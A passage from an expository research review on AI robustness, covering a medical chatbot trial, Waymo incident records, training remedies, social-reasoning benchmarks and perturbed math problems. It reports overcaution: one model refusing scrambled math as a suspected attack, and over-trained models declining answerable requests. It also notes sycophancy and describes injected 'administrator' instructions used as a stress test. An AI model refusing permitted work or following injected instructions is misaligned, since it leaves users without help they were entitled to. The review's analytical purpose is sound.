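Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. At that ratio, if people with a chatbot named a relevant condition 33% of the time, people without one would do so about 46% of the time.

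### Where the exchange broke down

Information went missing in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Unlike the simulated users in sharded conversations, participants often never gave all the information. Doctors ask questions because a patient may not know which symptoms matter.

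The models' advice also varied with small differences in wording, as it did when researchers altered patients' messages. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar terms. One reply recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant often left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. Choosing from the suggestions at random would give about 34%, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. The scoring explains part of the drop in accuracy, because a response counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and a shorter list has fewer chances to include one.

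The comparison between models and people is also uneven because the models received a complete case in the doctors' words. Participants with access to a chatbot did no better than the control group, and this result is stronger because it doesn't have that problem. The gap between models and participants was also much smaller for choosing an action than for naming conditions. The models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time on average, so participants who followed them perfectly would still have made many mistakes.

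Ordinary tests did not predict these failures. On some cases, a model scored over 80% on related questions from medical licensing exams while its users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each case were unrelated to those of real participants. They were also far too consistent, choosing an action that was either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case. Results from other tests with simulated users, including those on sharded conversations, may therefore differ from what real users would experience.

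The trial ran from August to October 2024 and tested no reasoning models, so its percentages are out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit. Newer models may still fail in the same way, because no model can use a symptom that the patient never mentions. A model could recover some of that information by asking better questions, and could make its suggestions easier to use by ranking them clearly. The participants were also acting out a case and were not ill themselves. Real patients know their own symptoms better, but they may be too frightened or unwell to describe them clearly.

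### What incident records leave out

The trial recorded every conversation and had an agreed answer for each case. Records of real use are usually incomplete and lack agreed answers. According to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from a federal safety official to Waymo, Austin's school district had by November 2025 documented 19 occasions on which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus. By January 2026, the number was 23 (Education Week, 2026). That would be a failure rate of 1.15% if Waymo's cars had met 2,000 stopped buses in the city, or 0.115% if they had met 20,000. Without the number of encounters, nobody can calculate the rate or compare it with that of human drivers, who also pass stopped buses.

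Crash counts have the same weakness. The California Assembly Transportation Committee noted that companies testing or operating driverless cars had reported 927 crashes to the federal regulator in 12 months. These companies must report even minor contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, the collision changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Most human drivers would not report such a bump, so comparing the raw count with police figures would make driverless cars look much more dangerous than they are.

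Near-misses create the opposite problem, because many leave no record. Austin knew about its violations because its school buses carried cameras, and a city without them might have counted none. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the federal school bus investigation began with media reports. In May 2026, SFist (2026) quoted a passenger who had posted that a Waymo car sped through a closed freeway among construction trucks, with police in pursuit. If the car had been empty, no passenger could have posted about it. A rise in reported incidents can therefore mean that the cars are getting worse, that there are more of them, or that more people are watching.

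Software updates make the record even harder to interpret, because each one changes the system. Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions, and miles driven before August 2025 are not evidence about a fault introduced in that month's release. The federal regulator opened a review of the school bus fix in November 2026 after finding that most of the incidents had occurred since Waymo completed it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The fix may have failed, but some later incidents may have had other causes, as the one with the remote worker did.

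Waymo, for its part, says it has had no school bus citations since March, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports. The two statements are compatible if the later incidents fell mostly between November and March. But a citation requires someone to notice the violation and police to act on it, and schools close for much of the summer. A clean record also proves less than it seems to. If cars failed at 1% of stopped buses, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent encounters would be

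0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Even 300 correct stops in a row would barely rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence, and only for the software version that made them.

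## What makes systems more robust?

A remedy can fix the failure that prompted it and leave related ones in place. Waymo's software update for school buses, for example, could not stop a remote worker from giving a car the wrong answer. The same problem arises with language models. Suppose developers train a model on arithmetic problems that arrive in pieces. If they then test it on database queries that arrive in pieces, they have changed only the subject. To find out whether the training helps with a new kind of shift, they could test the model on users who change their minds halfway through, but few published tests do this.

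### Training for the worst group

Standard training minimizes the average loss, so a small group counts for little. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the loss of whichever group does worst:

min_f max_g R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the expected loss of system f on group g. In practice, training alternates between two steps. It multiplies each group's weight q_g by exp(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's current loss and η sets the size of the step, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss, Σ_g q_g L_g.

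Take the customer-service system that receives formal messages and slang. Suppose the two groups start with equal weights, the loss is 0.2 on formal messages and 1.0 on slang, and η is 1. The new weight for slang is

0.5 × e^1.0 / (0.5 × e^0.2 + 0.5 × e^1.0) = 0.69,

and the weight for formal messages falls to 0.31. Slang now counts more than twice as much as formal language, although only 5% of the training messages contain it. Its weight keeps rising until its loss is no longer the larger of the two.

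This works only if someone has labeled the right groups. If developers grouped the messages by length, and slang was equally common in short and long ones, both groups would have about the same loss and the weights would barely change. In social tasks, the relevant group may depend on a relationship or local custom that nobody recorded. Developers also can't measure the training loss for a group that has no training examples.

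Good labels also can't make up for missing context. In an earlier example, "Fine, do what you like" expressed consent 90% of the time among friends planning an evening and 20% of the time between arguing couples. A system that sees only the words gets the highest accuracy in its worse context by predicting consent at random half the time, which makes it right 50% of the time in both. A system that also knew the context would be right 90% of the time for the friends and 80% for the couples, by predicting the more common meaning in each.

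Careful ordinary training often works as well as specialized methods. On the toxic comments in WILDS, Koh and colleagues used distributionally robust optimization to raise worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to about 70%, though average accuracy fell by roughly 2 points. But ordinary training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments reached about 69% worst-group accuracy. On most of their other datasets, the specialized methods did not consistently beat ordinary training. One reason is that a large network can fit almost every training example, so the loss is close to zero for every group and giving some groups more weight has little effect.

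### Rewarding social reasoning

Developers can also change what a model practices on and what earns it a reward. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, wrote 800 difficult multiple-choice questions about beliefs, emotions and intentions, often varying what a character could see or know. People answered 89% correctly and GPT-5 56%. The researchers then trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 700 of the questions by reinforcement learning. Leaving out the weights and a check on format, the reward was

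(answer + structure + content) × length.

For the structure reward, GPT-4o judged whether the model noticed social cues, interpreted them, worked out the characters' goals and chose a response, in that order. A separately trained model judged the content of each stage, such as whether it was faithful to the story. The length factor reduced the reward for repetitive or long-winded reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on eight social benchmarks.

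| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| Answer reward only | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| All rewards except length | 67.5% | 70.1% |
| All rewards except structure | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| All rewards except content | 65.2% | 70.2% |
| All rewards | 68.8% | 72.7% |

For the larger model, training on hard questions with a reward for the answer alone accounted for 11.3 of the 13.9 points gained. For the smaller model, the other rewards mattered more, accounting for about half the gain. Differences of two or three points can arise by chance between training runs, so the ranking of the individual rewards is uncertain. When trained without the structure reward, the two models are listed with identical scores in all six categories of the ToMBench benchmark, probably because of a copying error.

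Six of the eight benchmarks came from outside the training material. Among these, Qwen3-8B gained 35.0 points on SimpleToM, 18.8 on MotiveBench, 15.8 on Hi-ToM, 10.9 on EmoBench, 4.2 on TactfulToM and 0.3 on SocialIQa. The three largest gains are the hardest to interpret. A model could do well on SimpleToM just by assuming ignorance, and on Hi-ToM by using that benchmark's shortcut. On MotiveBench, the untrained Qwen3-8B started unusually low, at 68.8% compared with the smaller model's 84.4%. EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, gives better evidence of transfer because both models gained at least 10 points.

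Wu and colleagues also added plausible but irrelevant details to 40 stories that the trained Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 had both answered correctly. The two models remained about equally accurate, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote much longer reasoning. Versions of Qwen3-8B trained with fewer rewards did worse, but the comparison is unfair to them because the researchers had not chosen stories that those versions had answered correctly. The added details never changed the right answers, so the test measured surface invariance but not world responsiveness.

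### Spelling out moral judgments

In *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught small models the steps between a remark and a moral judgment of it. If a chatbot tells someone to brush their teeth with laundry detergent, the model identifies the action, its likely consequence, the moral value at stake (here, care for others) and the chatbot's attitude to the action. A DeepSeek model that was given the official answers wrote the training explanations.

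After training on 10,000 examples, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters chose correctly between "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" 74.8% of the time. The same model scored 65.3% after training on ordinary step-by-step explanations. It scored 20.5% after training on answers alone, which is below the 33% expected from guessing, so something other than weak moral reasoning probably went wrong.

Liu and colleagues drew the training and test items from the same collection, so they did not test a new kind of shift. They used only the 26% of items on which all annotators agreed, and reported the best of three training runs. The DeepSeek model itself scored 46.6% when asked for judgments directly. The small models may therefore have learned the annotators' labeling habits as much as a moral skill.

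### Practice with split instructions

There is better evidence of transfer, at least to new subjects, from training on sharded conversations, in which a problem arrives in pieces. Li et al. trained models on sharded mathematics and code problems, rewarding them for correct answers and for declining to answer when a necessary piece never came. Qwen3-8B then improved on sharded tasks it had not practiced, from 46.1% to 63.2% on database queries and from 48.5% to 52.3% on calling software tools.

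Training a model too much to decline requests harms its performance. Before this training, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B kept 58.8% of its single-message performance when instructions arrived in pieces. This rose to 71.9% when 10% of the training conversations lacked a piece of the instructions, but fell to 27.4% when half of them did, because the model began to decline requests it could have answered.

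In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep notes. At each turn, the model receives the question, the latest piece of information and its own note of at most 256 tokens, then rewrites the note. It has no access to earlier messages. Training used only grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

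| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 19.9%, 79.9% | 37.0%, 87.7% |
| Harder mathematics | 33.4%, 55.0% | 26.0%, 63.8% |
| The same, with 2 irrelevant passages between turns | 29.0%, 29.0% | 23.2%, 53.8% |
| The same, with 4 irrelevant passages between turns | 28.4%, 29.0% | 19.6%, 43.8% |

The irrelevant passages are a new kind of shift, and they almost eliminated the smaller model's gain. The larger model kept much of its gain and also improved on five collections of questions about long documents. Adding irrelevant passages to the training raised its score in the last row from 43.8% to 57.0%, so training on that shift still helped.

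Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the format, since the untrained models had no practice at keeping notes. A limit on response length also lowered their scores. When Luo and colleagues halved the limit from 1,024 tokens to 512, the untrained Qwen3-4B's score on harder mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.0%.

In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model's early guesses from distorting its later replies. They trained the model to bring the probability it gave each word of its reply closer to the probability it would have given if its earlier replies had been absent. For the final answer, they calculated that target probability with the complete instruction added to the input.

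This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average in sharded conversations from 52.8% to 66.1%, while its average on complete instructions fell from 79.3% to 78.6%. Training on worked examples raised the sharded average only to 53.0%. The method from *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), which rewards answers that the model would find likely if it had the whole request at once, reached 57.6%. However, the main results used a separate set of added weights for each type of task, trained on that same type, so they don't show whether the gains transfer to other types.

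Deleting the model's earlier replies before its final answer worked about as well as the training. Without training, deletion raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 47.4% to 63.9%, under a slightly different scoring method. Most of the gain came from software tools, where accuracy rose from 16.8% to 54.5%. But in the earlier experiment that replaced old replies with "Acknowledged", the average gain was much smaller and Python scores fell, so deletion is not a safe general rule.

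### Records of who knows what

Other remedies leave the model unchanged and add to its input. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had one model turn a story into a step-by-step record of what happened and what each character saw, did and thought. A second model then answered questions using both the story and the record. For the conversation about Linda's dog, such a record would show that Kailey had left before anyone mentioned the breed.

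The record beat step-by-step prompting alone in 30 of 35 combinations of model and test. GPT-4o rose from 81.3% to 92.7% on ToMi, and o1 rose from 41.5% to 62.3% on FANToM's strict measure. The reported gain of about 51% for o1 is relative to its original score. All the FANToM scores are multiples of 1/53, so o1 apparently got 11 more of 53 question sets right.

The record's content mattered more than its format. On 100 stories, GPT-4o scored 85% with no record, 88% with a record in a structured data format and 89% with the same facts as bullet points. A model could write useful records without being the best at answering. On a reworded version of ToMi, records written by o3-mini raised o1's score from 83.5% to 94.3%.

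Zhou and colleagues examined 64 remaining errors and traced 79.7% of them to mistakes in the records. They also had to add instructions for some tests, such as telling the model to assume that characters in ToMi know where everything is when they enter a room. Real conversations do not include such instructions. The tests did not include Ullman's altered stories, so they don't show whether a model would record that Sam can see through the bag.

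In a test of live interaction, an agent chose its next move after a model predicted how the other person might react. This raised the agents' scores for achieving their goals by up to 18%, but some pairings of agent and predictor did no better or did worse.

### Summaries and restatements

Long conversations can also take a lot of computation to process. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) condenses the history four exchanges at a time. A language model writes the condensed version, guided by examples of what to keep word for word, and a simple rule skips conversations that are too dense to shorten safely. This shortened the history of ten-turn conversations by up to 72%.

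Condensing the conversation history did not significantly change accuracy compared with using the full history (p = 0.118). Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on database queries, but the average history there shrank only from 105 tokens to 104, so the rise was probably chance. Condensing seemed more useful when the researchers added off-topic messages, improving accuracy by up to 7 points. The guiding examples had already shown the model how to drop irrelevant turns, so this challenge was not entirely new.

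Summaries can also lose important information. Removing the rule for dense conversations halved the score for describing tables, from 0.18 to 0.09. Summaries written without the guiding examples did worse and often left out the user's instructions.

Restating the whole request keeps all the details and has produced larger gains, as with the mediator that rewrites a conversation as one complete request. Repeating every message is less practical because the prompt grows with each turn and, as Singh and colleagues note, the model may answer old requests again. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the history and labels each message with a relevance score before the final answer. This improved results in all nine combinations of model and task tested. None of these methods is designed to recover the loss that Handa and Azad found when a search system receives a reworded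 question.

### When more context or reasoning doesn't help

Extra text helps only if the model can connect it to the decision. In the hospital-supply study, explaining how the arrangement was relevant to the decision helped, but adding trivia did not.

On SimpleToM, Wu and colleagues report a similar benefit from including the character's mental state in the prompt. GPT-5's average rose from 73.6% to 99.2%, above the 96.8% that Qwen3-8B reached after training. GPT-4o's rose only from 66.6% to 73.6%, so a model must also be able to use that information. Whoever writes the prompt also has to know which fact matters, and this is often the hard part.

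Longer reasoning does not reliably improve performance. Qwen3-8B trained without the length reward wrote about 250% more reasoning but scored 62.7% on Hi-ToM, compared with 70.8% when trained with it. Across all eight benchmarks, telling models to reason step by step raised GPT-5's average from 69.6% to 72.3% but lowered o3's from 74.5% to 71.6%.

### Targeted remedies and newer models

The training raised Qwen3-8B, a small, cheap model, to 72.7%. The much larger o3 had the best score, 74.5%, without this training.

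General progress has improved belief tracking more than any single remedy has. The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested handled most of the altered stories. On FANToM's strict measure, GPT-5.5 scored 55 points higher in 2026 than GPT-4 had in 2023, while a written record raised o1's score by 21 points. Newer models may have been trained on similar questions, so some of their improvement could come from targeted training rather than general progress. The written record was also available sooner. If the different samples and scoring methods are roughly comparable, it brought o1 to about the level that leading models later reached without one.

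General progress has been slower on instructions that arrive in pieces, where GPT-5.6 Luna's performance fell only about 6 points less than GPT-4o's. Targeted remedies have helped more. For example, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 13 points, and the mediator raised GPT-5.2's by 24. These figures come from different models and tasks, and the training studies used small models, so the same training might help a stronger model less.

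A remedy can also make a model worse in ways that the remedy's own test does not measure. For example, training a model to resist mistaken users made it less willing to accept evidence against its answer. Other remedies are narrow. Correcting models' assumptions about users, for instance, did little to reduce factual sycophancy.

Training on split instructions could have a similar side effect. In those studies, each new message added to the request and never contradicted an earlier one. A model that has learned to preserve every fact in its notes may keep Jay's target at 60 snowballs after he has changed it to 80.

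## Are social failures part of a general robustness problem?

Training against one kind of failure is more likely to help with another if both have the same cause. If models mishandle social situations for the same reason that they fail on reworded mathematics problems, developers could improve both by training models on such problems, which are easy to write and mark.

Poor results on social tests have four main explanations. Models may do badly under any distribution shift, and social situations may shift more than most. Models may be specifically weak at social reasoning, such as keeping track of what each person knows. The tests may be faulty and penalize reasonable answers. Or many social questions may have no single right answer, so that a model loses marks whenever it gives a minority answer.

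More than one explanation can be true, but they make different predictions about matched social and non-social questions, which share a format and are equally hard for people.

| Explanation | Result on matched items | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| General weakness | Social and non-social scores fall equally when items change | Models that are steady on one kind are steady on the other |
| Social weakness | Social scores are lower or fall further | The gap remains on sound items that people agree about |
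| Faulty tests | Social scores are lower | The gap closes once someone repairs the items |
| No single right answer | Social scores are lower | The gap appears only where people disagree |

Without matching, a lower social score may only mean that the social questions were harder.

### Social and physical scenes

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairly close comparison between physical and social questions. Its benchmark has 522 questions about things that photographs and silent video clips imply but do not show. A physical question might be whether two more books would fit on a shelf, and a social one might be who is paying the least attention in a meeting. Both kinds are open-ended and went through the same reviews, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every point on a list written by people.

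GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models in October 2026, scored 53.6% overall, while people scored 93.1%. The table compares the physical and social categories and leaves out two others, time and abstract patterns.

| | Physical | Social | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 89.1% | 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 46.1% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.9% | 34.8% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.5% | 40.0% | −2.5 |
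| Average of 25 models | 32.6% | 24.4% | 8.2 |

Social questions were the weakest of the four categories for 21 of the 25 models, which seems to favor a specific social weakness. However, people also found them harder than the physical ones, and the two categories use different media. About 75% of the social questions come with a video, compared with 35% of the physical ones, and models averaged 7.3 points lower on videos than on photographs. The difference in media could therefore account for about

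(0.75 − 0.35) × 7.3 = 2.9 points

of the models' gap. The same calculation for people, who scored 2.2 points lower on videos, gives 0.9. That leaves a gap of about 5.3 points for models and 4.9 for people, which is almost no difference. The adjustment is rough, because video scores may be low partly because so many of the videos are social, in which case it removes too much.

A 5-point gap in accuracy also reflects a larger relative difference in the odds of a right answer near 95% than near 30%. People's odds of answering correctly were 2.3 times as high on physical questions as on social ones, compared with 1.5 times for the average model. By that measure, the difference in difficulty between social and physical questions was greater for people than for models.

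### What goes wrong in social scenes

Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 assign a main cause to each of 8,573 wrong answers. Misreading someone's intentions, feelings or relationships accounted for only 23% of the errors on theory-of-mind questions and 11% of those on social roles and norms. Most of the other errors in these two categories came from missing the decisive clue or misidentifying a person, object or role. These were also the two most common causes across the whole benchmark.

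For example, one question asks who will be served next at an ice cream stand. GPT-6 Astra named a woman behind the man at the counter, but according to the official answer she was already being served. The model applied the logic of a queue correctly but misread who was where. In another question, from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), an aircraft's open access panels are the clue that the people around it are crew and not visitors.

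These labels do not rule out a social weakness. A model that hasn't learned why a glance matters will overlook the glance, and Claude would probably label that a missed clue. Claude assigned the causes from the written answers, without seeing the pictures.

Guo and colleagues ran a better test, using four models as agents that could crop and enlarge images and pick out individual video frames. On the 387 questions compared, with every question weighted equally, the models' average rose from 32.2% to 48.0% on social questions and from 40.8% to 49.3% on physical ones. The gap shrank from 8.6 points to 1.3, although enlarging a picture adds no knowledge about people. It shrank partly because many physical questions depend on depth, which enlarging a flat picture cannot recover. The agents also reasoned for longer, which may explain some of the improvement.

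Faulty questions and disagreement probably matter less in this benchmark than in most social tests. Reviewers kept only 522 of 3,466 proposed questions, and each of these needed unanimous approval in three rounds. But screening out disagreement means that the benchmark cannot measure how models handle it. It also does not alter its questions to see whether answers change, so it compares ability in the two areas, not robustness.

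### SimpleBench

Models have come much closer to people on written questions. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes a test of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social intelligence and trick wording. Nine people averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on an earlier SimpleBench leaderboard, and Claude Fable later scored 81.9%. The newest figure, 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, would put a model above the human average, but it comes from a third-party website, Tabbit.

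The human average comes from only nine people, so it is too uncertain to show whether people or models score higher. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the nine also answered only some of the questions. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error for the average would be about 7 points either way, and all the recent model scores would fall within it.

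A high overall score is also a poor measure of performance on social questions. If a fifth of the questions were social, a model that scored 86.6% overall could have answered all of the social ones correctly, or only 33% of them if it got every other question right. Separate scores for each type of question, for both models and people, would make SimpleBench much more useful for distinguishing between the four explanations.

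### Altered mathematics problems

If social failures reflect a general lack of robustness, models should also show this weakness in subjects with clear answers. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for it in math with GSM-Symbolic. They took 100 grade-school word problems from a popular test, GSM8K, and turned each into a template for 50 variants with new names and numbers. All 25 models did worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that language models lacked genuine logical reasoning. In other versions of the test, adding one clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

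In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main test with 20 of the same models. After accounting for 50 variants of one problem not being independent evidence, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. Adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight, so those models may have had trouble with arithmetic rather than unfamiliar wording.

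The remaining losses had no common cause. Gemma 2B, a small model, improved when the prompt made it list the quantities first, while Phi-2 improved when it could write a program to do the calculation. Llama 3 8B often returned nothing when it had to follow a new format. These explanations are tentative because they are based only on the models' answers. The other 12 models showed no significant loss, but this is weak evidence that they were robust. With only 100 original problems, a score of 80% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so the test could easily miss a small loss.

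Later studies have tried more kinds of change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 problems in six ways without changing the official answers. The table gives accuracy, weighted toward heavily altered problems.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
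| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing errors | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Padding | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

The two stronger models hardly reacted to any change except conflicting instructions, such as an added line telling them to disregard part of the problem or claiming to come from an administrator. This is the most social of the six changes, because the model has to choose whose instructions to follow. So a social element can cause errors even in pure arithmetic, much as an angry tone did in *TEMPER*. But the official answer is also most open to dispute here, because a model that ignores a number after a user says to ignore it may be following the latest request.

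Golsefid also made some problems impossible to answer. Three of the models detected an impossible premise only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, detected it 47% of the time. Even in mathematics, then, the same model may rank best on one kind of change and worst on another.

Some newer models lose little accuracy even when the text of much harder problems is disguised. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from a US mathematics competition in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or mixing in a second problem. The prompt explained how to undo every disguise except the simplest. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for some open models. The researchers capped the length of responses and counted unfinished ones as wrong,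 which may have exaggerated the larger losses.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model treat scrambled text as an attempted attack. A single robustness score would place it alongside the weakest open models, although the cause was different.

These results make a general weakness less likely, at least in the strongest models. GPT-5.4 could solve a competition problem written backwards, while its predecessor GPT-5.2 reversed its behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma when a persona changed from prose to bullet points. A mathematics problem has the same answer in any layout, and training rewards the model for finding it. The persona's instructions did not determine whether to cooperate, so the model had no comparable reason to make the same choice in both formats. The contrast therefore fits the fourth explanation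 as well as it fits a social weakness.

### Does robustness carry over between tasks?

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's robustness depends mostly on how well it has mastered the particular task. If robustness were instead a single trait, the models that are most robust in mathematics would also be most robust elsewhere. The researchers gave nine open models questions from six tests, ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to graduate-level science, and presented every question in 24 ways. A model counted as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across combinations of model and test, ordinary accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

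Part of this relationship is built into the measure. A model that always answers correctly must also answer consistently, so the two scores have to meet at 100%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues address this by comparing the models with a baseline that assumes independent errors. If a model had a 96% chance of being right on each version, it would be right on all 24 for only

0.96²⁴ ≈ 38%

of questions. On the film reviews, accuracy was between 95% and 97%, yet models were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions. This shows that errors cluster on certain questions, as one would expect if some questions are simply harder. It does not show that mastering a task makes a model robust.

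The exceptions also suggest that models differ in ways that accuracy does not capture. On a test of yes-or-no questions, two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Consistency measures only surface invariance, not world responsiveness.

If Ashury-Tahan and colleagues are right, models will become robust on social tasks as they master them, with little extra work on robustness. None of their six tests covered theory of mind or social norms, so this remains a prediction.

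### What a correlation would prove

If someone measured many models' robustness in mathematics and in social tasks and found a correlation of 0.6, general ability alone could explain it, since better models tend to do better at everything. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, a 2026 analysis of 156 models, a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores across ten benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) instead found several factors, three of them stable. Neither analysis measured how scores change when the questions change.

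A partial correlation removes the influence of ability. If A is robustness in mathematics, B is robustness in social tasks and C is general ability, it is

r_AB·C = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)].

If A and B each have a correlation of 0.75 with ability, the correlation of 0.6 between them shrinks to

(0.60 − 0.5625) / (1 − 0.5625) ≈ 0.09.

Even if a correlation remained after this step, it would not prove a common cause, because a developer who trains a model to handle typing errors may also train it to resist flattery. A correlation of zero would not rule out a common cause either, because if every model had the same weakness to the same degree, there would be no differences between models to correlate.

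Correlations are also imprecise when few models are tested. With nine models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.9. With 50 models, the range narrows to about 0.4 to 0.75, but even that assumes the models are independent, and several versions from one company are not.

Existing studies correlate the effects of different kinds of disturbance, but they do not compare social tasks with mathematics. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports moderate correlations after controlling for performance on undisturbed tasks. It also controls for the model tested, which removes any consistent difference between models. The result therefore suggests that some tasks are easy to disrupt in several ways, but it provides little evidence about whether the same is true of some models.

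Correlations can also depend on the subject area. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models, which score other models' responses during training, against two kinds of disturbance. Vulnerability to one correlated strongly with vulnerability to the other in code (0.70), moderately in conversation (0.47) and not significantly in mathematics (0.38).

The best evidence for a trait of the whole model comes from internal activity. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) traced how a disturbance spreads through the layers of two small models and found that each model's pattern was nearly the same on three benchmarks. But Llama 3 8B, which had the larger internal disturbance, kept more of its correct answers than Phi-3.5 did (87% to 90%, compared with 60% to 72%).

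### One cause or several?

Several results suggest that social and non-social failures share some causes. Reasoning made answers steadier when de Haan and colleagues altered theory-of-mind stories, and the models that coped best with disguised mathematics were also reasoning models. Some errors that look social may be spatial, as de Haan and colleagues suggest for the two stories that almost every model failed.

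Models' own earlier text also causes errors in both social and non-social tasks. When Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated mathematics problems in one message, open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on the last problem as more came before it. Sharded conversations, in which the user explains a task bit by bit, show a similar effect, and most of the tasks tested involved programming, databases or arithmetic. Explaining things this way is a social habit, but the resulting errors are not specific to social reasoning.

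Other results are hard to explain by a single general weakness. In Decrypto, several newer models were worse than Llama 3.1 70B at setting aside what they alone knew, although newer models are generally better at mathematics. The persona layout that disrupted one model left another almost unaffected. Reasoning doesn't help on every task. According to *FLUKE* (2025), reasoning models were more robust than ordinary ones on mathematics and sentiment, but less robust at spotting contradictions in dialogue. On the visual questions, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from lowest to highest added 15.5 points in the social category and 12.5 in the physical one. For Claude Opus 5.5, the gains were 0.9 and 9.1 points.

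*LANTERN* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently steadier, and that the size of the drop in performance depended on both the change and the benchmark. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), the ranking of disturbances depended on the measure, and the results did not support a uniform ranking of model families by robustness. The evidence fits a few partly shared causes better than a single weakness. Missed clues and interference from earlier text affect both social and non-social tasks, while failing to set aside private knowledge may be more specific to reasoning about people.

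Neither of the other two explanations accounts for all the failures. Faulty items inflated the error rates on SocialIQa and ToMi, but models still made mistakes on the items that remained after the audit. Disagreement between people explains much of the mismatch on moral dilemmas, but it can't explain errors on questions with undisputed answers, such as where a person who has just moved a cat thinks it is.

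### An experiment to separate the explanations

A cleaner test would use pairs of questions with the same logic, only one of which involves a mind. Psychologists have long compared false beliefs with outdated photographs for this reason. In the social version, Jay leaves his keys in a drawer and goes out, Ana moves them to a bowl, and the question is where Jay thinks they are (the drawer). In the other version, a camera photographs the keys in the drawer before Ana moves them, and the question is where the photograph shows them (also the drawer).

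Each question would then change in two ways. Rewriting it as bullet points should leave the answer alone. Letting Jay watch through the window, or having the camera take its picture after the move, should change the answer to the bowl. Let S be accuracy on the social questions and N accuracy on the others. The quantity of interest is

D = (S_original − S_altered) − (N_original − N_altered).

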